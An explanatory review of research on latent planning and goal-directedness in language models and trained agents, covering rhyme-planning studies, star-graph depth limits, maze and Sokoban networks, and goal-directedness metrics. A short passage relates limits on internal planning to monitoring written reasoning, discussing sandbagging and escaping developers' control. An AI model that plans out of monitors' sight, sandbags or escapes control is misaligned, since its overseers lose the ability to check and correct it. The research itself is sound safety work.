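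Subramani suspects that the improvement comes from Astra's reported looped design, but says OpenAI attributes it to greater intelligence, not recurrence. If a looped model works out the name of a city late in one loop, then in the next loop it can reuse the layers that store facts about cities. This could help with chains of facts without much extra depth, but Subramani did not test the explanation on Astra's activations.

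### Why depth on star graphs does not carry over

Xu and colleagues expected the ceiling to persist in the strongest models, and no published test of Astra on star graphs contradicts them. But depth can vary a lot within one model. Astra manages ten hops in a lookup task but only four or five with uncommon facts.

One reason is that a step means something different in each task. An edge in a star graph is written in the prompt, and following it requires only matching two labels. A remembered fact has to be available in a layer after the one where the model comes to need it. In a search, a step also includes comparing options. An older experiment tested comparison separately by asking GPT-4-turbo to pick the list entry with the highest value. The model had some success when the instructions came first, so that it could score each entry while reading it. It failed when the instructions came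 last, though it also had trouble computing a single value that way.

How far a model can plan also depends on its training data. Unlike star graphs, ordinary problems often have local cues, and a good heuristic can replace several steps. Ordinary text also contains easy and hard versions of many problems, which may teach a model a chain of steps gradually, as Saparov and colleagues' mixture of distances did. A model could learn to plan further on familiar kinds of problem than it does after training only on problems of a single depth.

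Xu and colleagues see the ceiling as support for monitoring written reasoning, since a model that can't plan far internally has to write its plans down. The protection this gives depends on how many steps a harmful plan requires. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, takes at most about three steps, while escaping its developers' control would take many more.

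## Words that language models choose in advance

In a star-graph task, the model is given its target, but a model writing a rhyming couplet has to choose the rhyme word itself. It could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the final word first and then write a line that leads to it.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes couplets. In the main example, the model follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers had set out to show that the model does not plan. They expected it to combine rhyme and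 meaning only when it reached the last word.

To trace the computation, the team approximated the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, much as Lin and colleagues later did for Leela. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. They then tested their account of how the features interact by changing features in the original model.

In the carrot couplet, the important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later raised the probability of those words. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between by activating features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

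When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit," without the comparison to a rabbit. When they injected a feature for "green" from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. The team drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word occurred. Changing the planned word had an effect only at the line break.

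The team also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, it normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One published example counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

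Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the 30 million features may not include ones for the relevant words. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this kind of evidence into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

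- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

The second condition excludes cases where a model merely has a later word available. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whether or not it represented Austin, so it isn't planning. A successful probe is even weaker evidence of planning, because a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no plan.

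Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article depends on the noun that follows. A model that would write "accountant" 70% of the time and "bookkeeper" 30% should give "an" a probability of 70%, which it can't compute without information about the noun.

In tests of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all five chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the 14B model did so for "an". The two smallest always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between. In a similar task with "is" and "are", models below 14B could work out the upcoming number but still failed to make the verb agree with it, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

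Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features for the planned noun. Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the models' errors. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they have the beginnings of the mechanism. When those models fail, far fewer of these features are active than when they succeed. The interventions had almost no effect on "a", which the models write by default.

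The "accountant" features raise the score of "an" partly through other features that select the article. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the interventions, the effects were much smaller, so the simpler explanation, a direct effect on "an", can't explain the whole result. They also think the models are unlikely to treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would require no planning, because the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number hardly form a unit.

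### Planning a whole line

To choose between "a" and "an", a model needs to anticipate only the word that follows. To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it seemed to plan little when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and copy the sound it had to match.

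Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the features for that sound with those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which meets the first condition. To check the second, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under the intervention, then had the model finish each one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the new line did not lead up to that rhyme any better than the original.

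In a small minority of couplets, the larger models seemed to plan a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen also added such features while the models were continuing simple stories. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word the feature represented, but few outputs were coherent, contained the word and also adapted to it.

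In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. They drew a broader conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism", though it was weaker in the smaller models. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 first lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for the other. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at a single token.

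Steering changed the rhyme and often the words before it. Gemma-2 9B, a Google model, wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered toward words like "light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the original one without steering.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to fill it in. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, at similar rates for steered lines. The team also found backward planning in question answering, where steering a model from "eye" toward "heart" at the end of a question shifted the article before the organ's name from "an" toward "a".

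Since both studies included Qwen-3 models, the difference probably comes from the tests. Maar and colleagues remove every other cue to the rhyme, so their test can detect even a slight tendency in the remaining words. Hanna and Ameisen keep steering the model toward the new rhyme, so a line that passes the first test could easily fail theirs, because its words have to add to an already strong cue.

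The model could also pass the first test without a plan. After a first line about the night, the second line is likely to be about the moon or stars, so "light" is a likely ending whether or not the model chose it in advance. Steering could have a similar effect if the average activations for a rhyme carry some of the meaning of its most common words.

### Rhyme information that the model does not use

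Steering at the last word of the first line has another weakness as evidence of planning. That word sets the rhyme, so changing its activations may have the same effect as changing the word in the prompt. The model could still select a rhyme only at the end of the second line, using information from the first. Finding the plan at the line break, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is better evidence that the model prepared the rhyme in advance. In Maar and colleagues' study, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B.

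Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes at the line break could often predict the rhyming word about eight tokens ahead, and did so more accurately in larger models. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

Ma and Rui then used patching to test whether the models use this information. They replaced the activations at one position, in all layers at once, with those from a first line that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme.

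| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, patching the line break worked at most 7% of the time. These models relied on the last word throughout, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. Attention may copy information there without any later computation using it.

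In Gemma-3 27B, patching the last word stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Five attention heads carry information from the last word to the line break, and they produce about 90% of the effect of patching everything at the line break in the best single layer. The experiments used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between this model and the others is large. Size alone does not explain the gap, because Llama-3.1 70B is much larger. Ma and Rui do not explain what makes Gemma-3 27B different.

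### How often a model plans

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2 2B. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," using one of the two rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented in advance. Nainani and colleagues counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a specific later word and if suppressing it changed the next word, removed the later word and changed at least one word between them. No feature met these criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote that word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

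They then examined 60 simple programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model can solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item. It wrote a comma after the list's name, which left room to specify the second item later with the index 1. When the team suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

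Without instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for both the correct continuation of a formula and a wrong one, and suppressing the features for the wrong one led it to produce the right formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning makes the model better at selecting plans but does not create the ability to plan.

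Some of these classifications are doubtful. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the team traced a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. But tetrahedral numbers apparently appear in the prompt only after that word, and information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "find" can't contain a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing a feature for "2" there may have disrupted the program for some other reason.

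Much of the disagreement about couplets comes from what each study counts as planning.

| Study | Models | Main test | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Change features for a planned word at the line break | The whole line changes; planned words found in about half of poems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Steer at the end of the first line, then refill the last word without the first line | Planning in all models, weaker in small ones |
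| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Check whether the steered line makes the new rhyme easier | Forward planning, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Patch the line break | An effect only in Gemma-3 27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B | Suppress features for one specific later word | Improvisation in the carrot couplet |

If a model looks back for the rhyme only when it needs one, steering at the last word would affect it, but patching at the line break would not. A model that chose only a sound in advance, rather than a particular word, could fail Nainani and colleagues' test. The evidence that a model chooses a specific word in advance and shapes the whole line around it is strongest in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The smaller open models show mostly short-range planning or a rhyme carried over from the first line.

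### How far ahead, and along how many paths

How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and on finding paths in graphs. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured the *mutual information* between codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about another.

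In the grammar task, the activations before the model began to write were most informative about its first choice. They contained about a fifth as much information about the tenth token after that. In the path task, the activations remained highly informative about later nodes. On short paths, they contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. This fits a model that works backward from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network does.

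Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When the model wrote one correct path, its earlier activations still contained information about the other. With ordinary next-token training, they contained 7.6 times as much information about the unchosen correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on longer ones. Training the model to predict several tokens at once gave ratios of 6.3 on short paths and 1.8 on longer ones.

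The model therefore represents correct alternatives that it doesn't choose. However, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change these representations to see whether the choice depends on them. A model that checks which nodes connect to the goal would have information about both correct paths, even if it never compared them.

### Preparation and shared features

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) proposed two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token might prepare for later ones. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at the current token that is useful only later. Training can produce this because later tokens read earlier activations through attention, so training on an error at token 20 also adjusts the computations at token 5. Under the *breadcrumbs* explanation, features that help with the next token also happen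 to help with later ones.

Wu and colleagues used *myopic training* to separate the two. This method stops later errors from adjusting earlier activations, so the model can't learn to pre-cache. If it performs as well as an ordinary model, pre-caching was not important.

The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. The model reads a random number x at each position. Usually it has to repeat x, but with probability p it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Computing sin(10x) at each position doesn't help with the current answer but makes later sums much easier. With p = 0.3, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached a loss of 0.003, compared with 1.03 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed each sine in advance.

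Myopic training only slightly reduced the performance of a GPT-2-sized model on natural language, which favors the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The reduction grew with model size and was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Latent planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense doesn't require pre-caching. A feature can meet both of their conditions and still have developed because it improves the next prediction. The "accountant" features, for example, help the model choose "an", which is the next token. Similarly, people often write a line of verse to fit its rhyme, so guessing the rhyme helps a model predict the words that lead up to it.

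Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why such planning seems to appear late. A model has to learn separately how to prepare for each kind of target, and it learns simpler ways to reduce the loss first. Poor planning also doesn't disrupt later predictions during training, because the model continues from the training text. If it fails to predict "an", the word is still there in the text, and the model can go on to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning might favor planning more because the model has to continue from its own words, but they did not test this.

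### Which parts of a search are present

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents at least two candidate endings for the carrot couplet, and the chosen one influences the words before it. Hudson lists both generating options and selecting among them as substeps. Lindsey and colleagues also showed that the model's output depends on these representations, a dependence that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not show for the unchosen paths.

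A search would also have to score the candidates, for example by working out possible lines ending in "rabbit" and "habit" and comparing them. None of these studies found such a step. The sound of "grab it" may just activate "rabbit" more strongly than "habit". The intended ending then affects the choice of the next word, whereas lookahead would start from a possible next word and compute what would follow, which the model does not appear to do. Learned associations could be enough to produce this effect, such as one between an animal at the end of a line and a comparison before it.

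The evidence against scoring is weak, however, because the methods capture only part of what the model computes. The strength of a candidate's activations could serve partly as its score, as it seems to in the Sokoban network. To show that a model simulates the consequences of its choice, researchers would have to find a representation of the unwritten line and change it so that "rabbit" no longer fits. If the model then switched to "habit" before writing any of the line, that would show that its choice of rhyme depends on the line each rhyme leads to.

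## Whether partial lookahead makes a network goal-directed

Claude 3.5 Haiku can prepare a line of verse to end on a chosen rhyme word, but no study has found it comparing the lines that different words would lead to. The Sokoban network chooses between routes, but it favors the one that connects first. Both networks have something like a target but only part of a search. To decide whether that gives them goals, it helps to consider the properties of a full search separately, because a network can have some of these properties without the others.

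### Four properties of a full search

A program that searches tic-tac-toe to the end of the game has all four:

- **Depth.** The program follows every line of play until someone wins or the board is full.
- **An evaluator that works in new situations.** Three in a row is a win in every position, including positions the program has never processed before.
- **A goal that can be changed.** In the reversed game, where three in a row loses, a programmer only has to swap the scores for winning and losing. The rest of the program then plays the new game perfectly.
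- **A model of consequences.** The program contains the rules, so it can compute the board that any move produces.

Trained networks often have some of these without the others. Leela Zero's ladder channel, for example, gives the same answer a very deep lookahead would, but has no model of the moves in between.

### A coin in a corridor

Suppose an agent (A) moves one cell at a time through a corridor of twelve cells and has to reach a coin (C).

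```
 1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
          C     A
```

In training, the coin was always in cell 12, so the agent learned an evaluator that gives higher scores to cells further to the right. For simplicity, each cell's score is its number. The agent also looks three steps ahead. It gives each three-step sequence 20 points if the sequence reaches a coin, and otherwise the score of the cell where the sequence ends. From cell 6, the agent compares the best sequence that starts with a step left to the best one that starts with a step right.

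| Coin in | Best score after a step left | Best score after a step right | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | 20 (reaches the coin) | 9 | Left |
| Cell 2 | 7 (left, then right twice) | 9 | Right |

The agent turns around for the coin in cell 4 but not for the one in cell 2, which is four steps away. Each step to the right takes it farther from that coin, so it ends up at the right end of the corridor.

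An evaluator that measures the distance to the coin would not have this problem, even with one step of lookahead. With the coin in cell 2, a step left puts the agent 3 cells from the coin and a step right puts it 5 cells away, so the agent goes left. The same evaluator works in a corridor of any length.

More depth helps the first agent much less. With a depth of 4, it would collect the coin in cell 2. But if it started in cell 50 of a 100-cell corridor, and a coin were worth more than any cell, it would still walk away from the coin if the coin were in any of the 45 cells more than 4 steps to its left. The evaluator determines the agent's goal beyond the horizon of the lookahead. The worst-case bound for game engines has the same limitation, because depth reduces the effect of a bad evaluator without removing it.

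The other two properties can also occur separately here. If a researcher changed the lookahead to recognize keys instead of coins, the agent would turn around for keys up to three cells away and otherwise keep going right. The researcher would have to change the evaluator to change where the agent goes the rest of the time. If someone built a wall between cells 4 and 5, an agent whose model included walls would ignore the coin in cell 4, while an agent with a model of an empty corridor would keep walking into the wall.

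### One objective, many, or none

Taufeeque and colleagues make the strongest claim about a real network, which is that their Sokoban network conclusively shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They compare the path activations, which the network uses to choose between routes, to a Q function, which estimates how good an action is in a given state.

These activations leave out the training penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this benign, but it is the kind of gap between a network's objective and its training objective that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. A 2023 paper had already argued that transformers optimize a regression loss internally when they learn from examples in a prompt, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't count that as agentic behavior.

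Their case is good because they can identify the weights that build and compare the routes. It is less clear that the network has an "explicitly represented" objective, as the 2019 definition requires. A route's strength reflects both where it leads and how soon its two ends met, so the network doesn't score routes separately from building them.

Wentworth focuses more on whether a search can be given new goals. A route planner is *retargetable* because it accepts any start and any destination. Wentworth argues that efficient search needs this property. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner may first look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different goal. A search that calls itself on such subproblems has to accept goals as inputs.

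The heuristics that guide such a search can be equally general. One way to produce them is to *relax* a problem by ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze without walls, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance can guide a search through the real maze toward any exit. The distance evaluator in the corridor is general in the same way because it takes the coin's position as an input. The evaluator that scores positions farther right more highly has its goal built in, so moving the coin does not retarget it.

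Vendrov had argued that training does not favor inner search, but reported a substantial change of view in a comment on Wentworth's essay. The comment called such general ways of producing heuristics a strong argument for expecting inner search, but added that the argument from subproblems applies only to recurrent networks. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that we should also expect general search because agents in the real world often face problems for which they can't have memorized even a roughly correct answer, and failure may be fatal.

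Hudson doubts that finding a search would reveal a goal. If a network builds its search from many heuristics, those heuristics may serve different objectives. The network might even compare options inconsistently, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Such a network would have no single objective for a researcher to read or replace. The corridor agent is a mild case, because its lookahead favors coins and its evaluator favors the right.

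Alexander Turner, who later supervised the maze study discussed below, expected something in between. In a comment on *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Turner predicted generally useful circuits that "get subroutine-called by many different value shards". A shard is a learned drive that is active in certain situations. On this view, a network has many goals that share the same planning machinery. The machinery would also be retargetable, as Wentworth expects, because it has to work for every shard that uses it. Turner was more interested in what a network's computation is for than in how much mesa-optimization it does.

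Vendrov also expected search to be more brittle than control at the same level of capability, and more likely to generalize in a catastrophically wrong way. He was unsure how far this holds, and thought that either kind of system could be lethal if it were capable enough. Mikulik's intuition, by contrast, was that a searching system is the one that keeps working on unfamiliar inputs.

The two claims are compatible if a search is directed at the wrong goal. If the corridor had a wall with a detour around it, an agent that follows the rule "always go right" would get stuck, while one that searches for the rightmost cell would find the detour and still ignore the coin. But lookahead can also correct a bad goal, as when the corridor agent turns around for the coin in cell 4. Whether more search does more harm depends on what the lookahead checks for along the way.

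### A maze network that can be partly redirected

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a real network with much the same problem as the corridor agent. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to find cheese in random mazes. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5×5 area. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

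The team studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model with three distances as inputs predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice depends partly on the layout. One input, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after the team accounted for the number of steps. An agent that planned its route would have no reason to use a distance that ignores walls. The team concludes that seeing cheese nearby triggers the network's pursuit of it.

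Among the 128 channels about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 that are active where the cheese is. They replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

They then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. To measure this over all possible destinations, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to each square. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the team had not found all the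 relevant parts of the network. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were the hardest to target.

These edits may have changed only where the network registers the cheese, not its goal. In the corridor, this would be like moving the coin rather than making the agent look for keys. Another of the team's experiments supports this interpretation. They calculated how the network's activations differ with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted this difference while the network was running. The network often behaved as if it could not see the cheese. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more.

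The team could manipulate the pull toward the corner separately. Adding a similar vector for the top right made the network more likely to go there, and the team could combine this edit with subtracting the cheese vector. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later project on the same network, found channels in the last convolutional layer that each represent a direction. When the cheese is outside the training area, these channels often point toward the top right instead. The two drives fit Turner's description of shards fairly well, although the edits do not show whether the drives share any planning mechanism.

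*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, comes closer to changing what a network pursues. The network had learned a game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. In the test maze there were no locks, and each object was at the end of a separate arm. The network could have gone straight to the gem, but in 93% of runs it went to the blue key.

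Adding the same number to every activation in one layer changed which object the agent went to, but the agent could still find its way through the maze. With an offset of +4.8, it went to the green key in 94% of runs, and with −5.8, it went to the red key in 52%. The network seems to use the same channels for all four objects and to distinguish them partly by the level of activation, so the targets share at least some machinery.

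The author found the right offsets by trial and error, though, and acknowledges that they push the network into states it does not normally enter. Steering to the gem worked in at most 50% of runs, and only from the first layer. The evidence that activation levels are linked to regions of the maze is stronger. When the author set activations in three of the four arms to zero, a value within the normal range, the agent always went to the fourth arm.

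Neither maze study tested whether the network looks ahead. A network can therefore be partly retargetable without evidence that it searches, even though Wentworth treats retargetability as a key feature of search. Similarly, anyone can give a language model a new goal by changing the prompt, but this does not show that the model represents the goal in one place or searches for ways to reach it.

### Measuring goal-directedness

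Several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness without first deciding what counts as search. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. Their measure compares two predictions of what the system will do. One assumes that it acts at random, and the other assumes that it pursues a goal with some degree of reliability. For a single decision with n options, the score is

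E[log p(a)] − log(1/n),

where a is the action the system takes and p(a) is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives it. The prediction has the form p(a) ∝ exp(β·U(a)), where U is the expected utility of the action. The measure uses whichever β fits the behavior best, so an unreliable agent can still get a positive score.

The paper's example is a mouse that goes toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20%. The goal-based prediction gives an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

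During training, the corridor agent always goes right and always goes toward the coin, so both goals score 0.69 and the measure can't distinguish between them. Suppose a tester then starts the agent in cell 6 and puts the coin in each of the other eleven cells once. The agent's first step is toward the coin in nine cases and to the right in eight. The score is now 0.22 for approaching the coin and 0.11 for going right.

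If the tester uses only cells 1 and 2, the agent always walks away from the coin, but the score for the coin goes back up to 0.69. This happens because the measure gives consistently avoiding something as high a score as consistently seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying by a sign would fix this. They also acknowledge the larger problem that the score depends on the situations in which someone observes the system. They suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behavior after the situation changes, and that examining a network's internals could help find it.

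In experiments on a small grid with a cliff, the score fell as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell as the target area grew from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still played optimally. More policies do well when the target is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

A low score on this measure may also mean that the system pursues the goal but isn't good at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how much of its ability a model uses:

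goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Testing each ability separately gives an estimate of R_c.

In one task, a language model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained random error. All eight models tested in March and April 2025 took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most did not fully use their abilities, and the models ranked similarly across four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level it was capable of. Everitt and colleagues caution that a model may have other trained aims, such as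 keeping its answers short, and that their score covers only the goal in the prompt.

This measure is also ambiguous, because whether the agent fails to use an ability or lacks it depends on whether the limit on its lookahead counts as a limit on what it can do. In the corridor, suppose a first step toward the coin counts as 1 and a step away as 0, with the coin again in each of the other eleven cells once. Acting at random gives an average of 1/2, and the agent gets 9/11. If the agent is capable of always stepping toward the coin, its score is 0.64. If it can't detect a coin more than three cells away, its score is 1, because it could not do any better. A coin it can't detect must be in cell 1, 2, 10, 11 or 12, so going right is the best guess.

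In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioral tests with probes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids of up to 15×15 squares. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. The probes recovered a rough map from the model's activations, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A researcher can use such a map to check whether a bad move made sense given where the model represented the goal.

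Everitt and colleagues cite a distinction from psychology between goal-directed behavior, which depends on the value of its outcome, and habit, which continues even when the outcome no longer matters. Arghal and colleagues' behavioral tests of GPT-OSS-20B also address this distinction. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Few of its moves were mistakes, but 75% of the mistakes were moves toward the key.

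In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. GPT-OSS-20B took the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key. The network in the Cape Town thesis behaved much more habitually, nearly always going for a blue key that opened nothing. However, GPT-OSS-20B had the advantage of being able to reason in writing before each move.

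### Objections to measuring it at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One objection is that the same behavior fits many goals, depending on how finely an observer describes them. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger, and adding another condition always produces another candidate. They also object to looking for goals inside a system, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behavior and part of a goal may lie in the environment, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for anything yellow.

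To support the second objection, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in larger networks, because the classifiers used only raw weights. Probes and patching use the activations on particular inputs, and Mini and colleagues did find a representation of the cheese there.

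The first objection is harder to answer in general, but it often doesn't matter in practice. In the corridor's training data, "the coin", "the right end" and "the coin at the right end" all describe the agent's behavior equally well. Moving the coin separates the first two. There are always finer descriptions, but an observer only needs to distinguish those that predict different behavior in situations that matter. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend observing systems in realistic simulations, and accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

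### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

The dispute over whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer is mostly about the definition. People who agree on how the network builds and selects routes can still disagree on whether path strength is an explicitly represented objective. The exchange between Vendrov and Wentworth over what counts as search is also about definitions, and no finding about a network would settle it. Oliver Sourbut, who shared Vendrov's worry that Wentworth's definition is too broad, would reserve "search" for processes that propose options and weigh them.

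Other disagreements lead to different predictions.

| Question | Possible experiment |
|---|---|
| Can the Sokoban planner take a new goal? | Activate the channels that mark targets at an empty square and check whether routes grow toward it. Then try to make the network push boxes onto another kind of object. |
| Do separate drives share planning circuits, as Turner expects? | Disable the components that plan a route to one kind of object and measure how well the network still reaches the others. |
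| Do a network's comparisons imply a single objective, which Hudson doubts? | Offer the options in pairs and look for cycles in its choices. |
| Does search generalize worse than control, as Vendrov expects? | Train networks that do equally well but look ahead by different amounts, then move the goal. |

The last experiment would be the hardest to interpret, since networks that perform equally well in training may differ in more than how far they look ahead. Its results could also vary by task. In the corridor, more lookahead makes the agent better at reaching coins because the lookahead recognizes them. If the lookahead used only the evaluator's scores, more of it would not help.

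A simpler experiment would be to move the goal away from its usual place one step at a time and record when the network stops pursuing it. If it stopped abruptly at a fixed number of steps, that would suggest a short lookahead combined with an evaluator that scores something else higher. If the stopping point depended instead on straight-line distance, as it partly does in the maze network, the network would more likely be reacting to what is nearby. A network that kept pursuing the goal at any distance would probably have an evaluator that takes the goal's position as an input, and might need hardly any lookahead.
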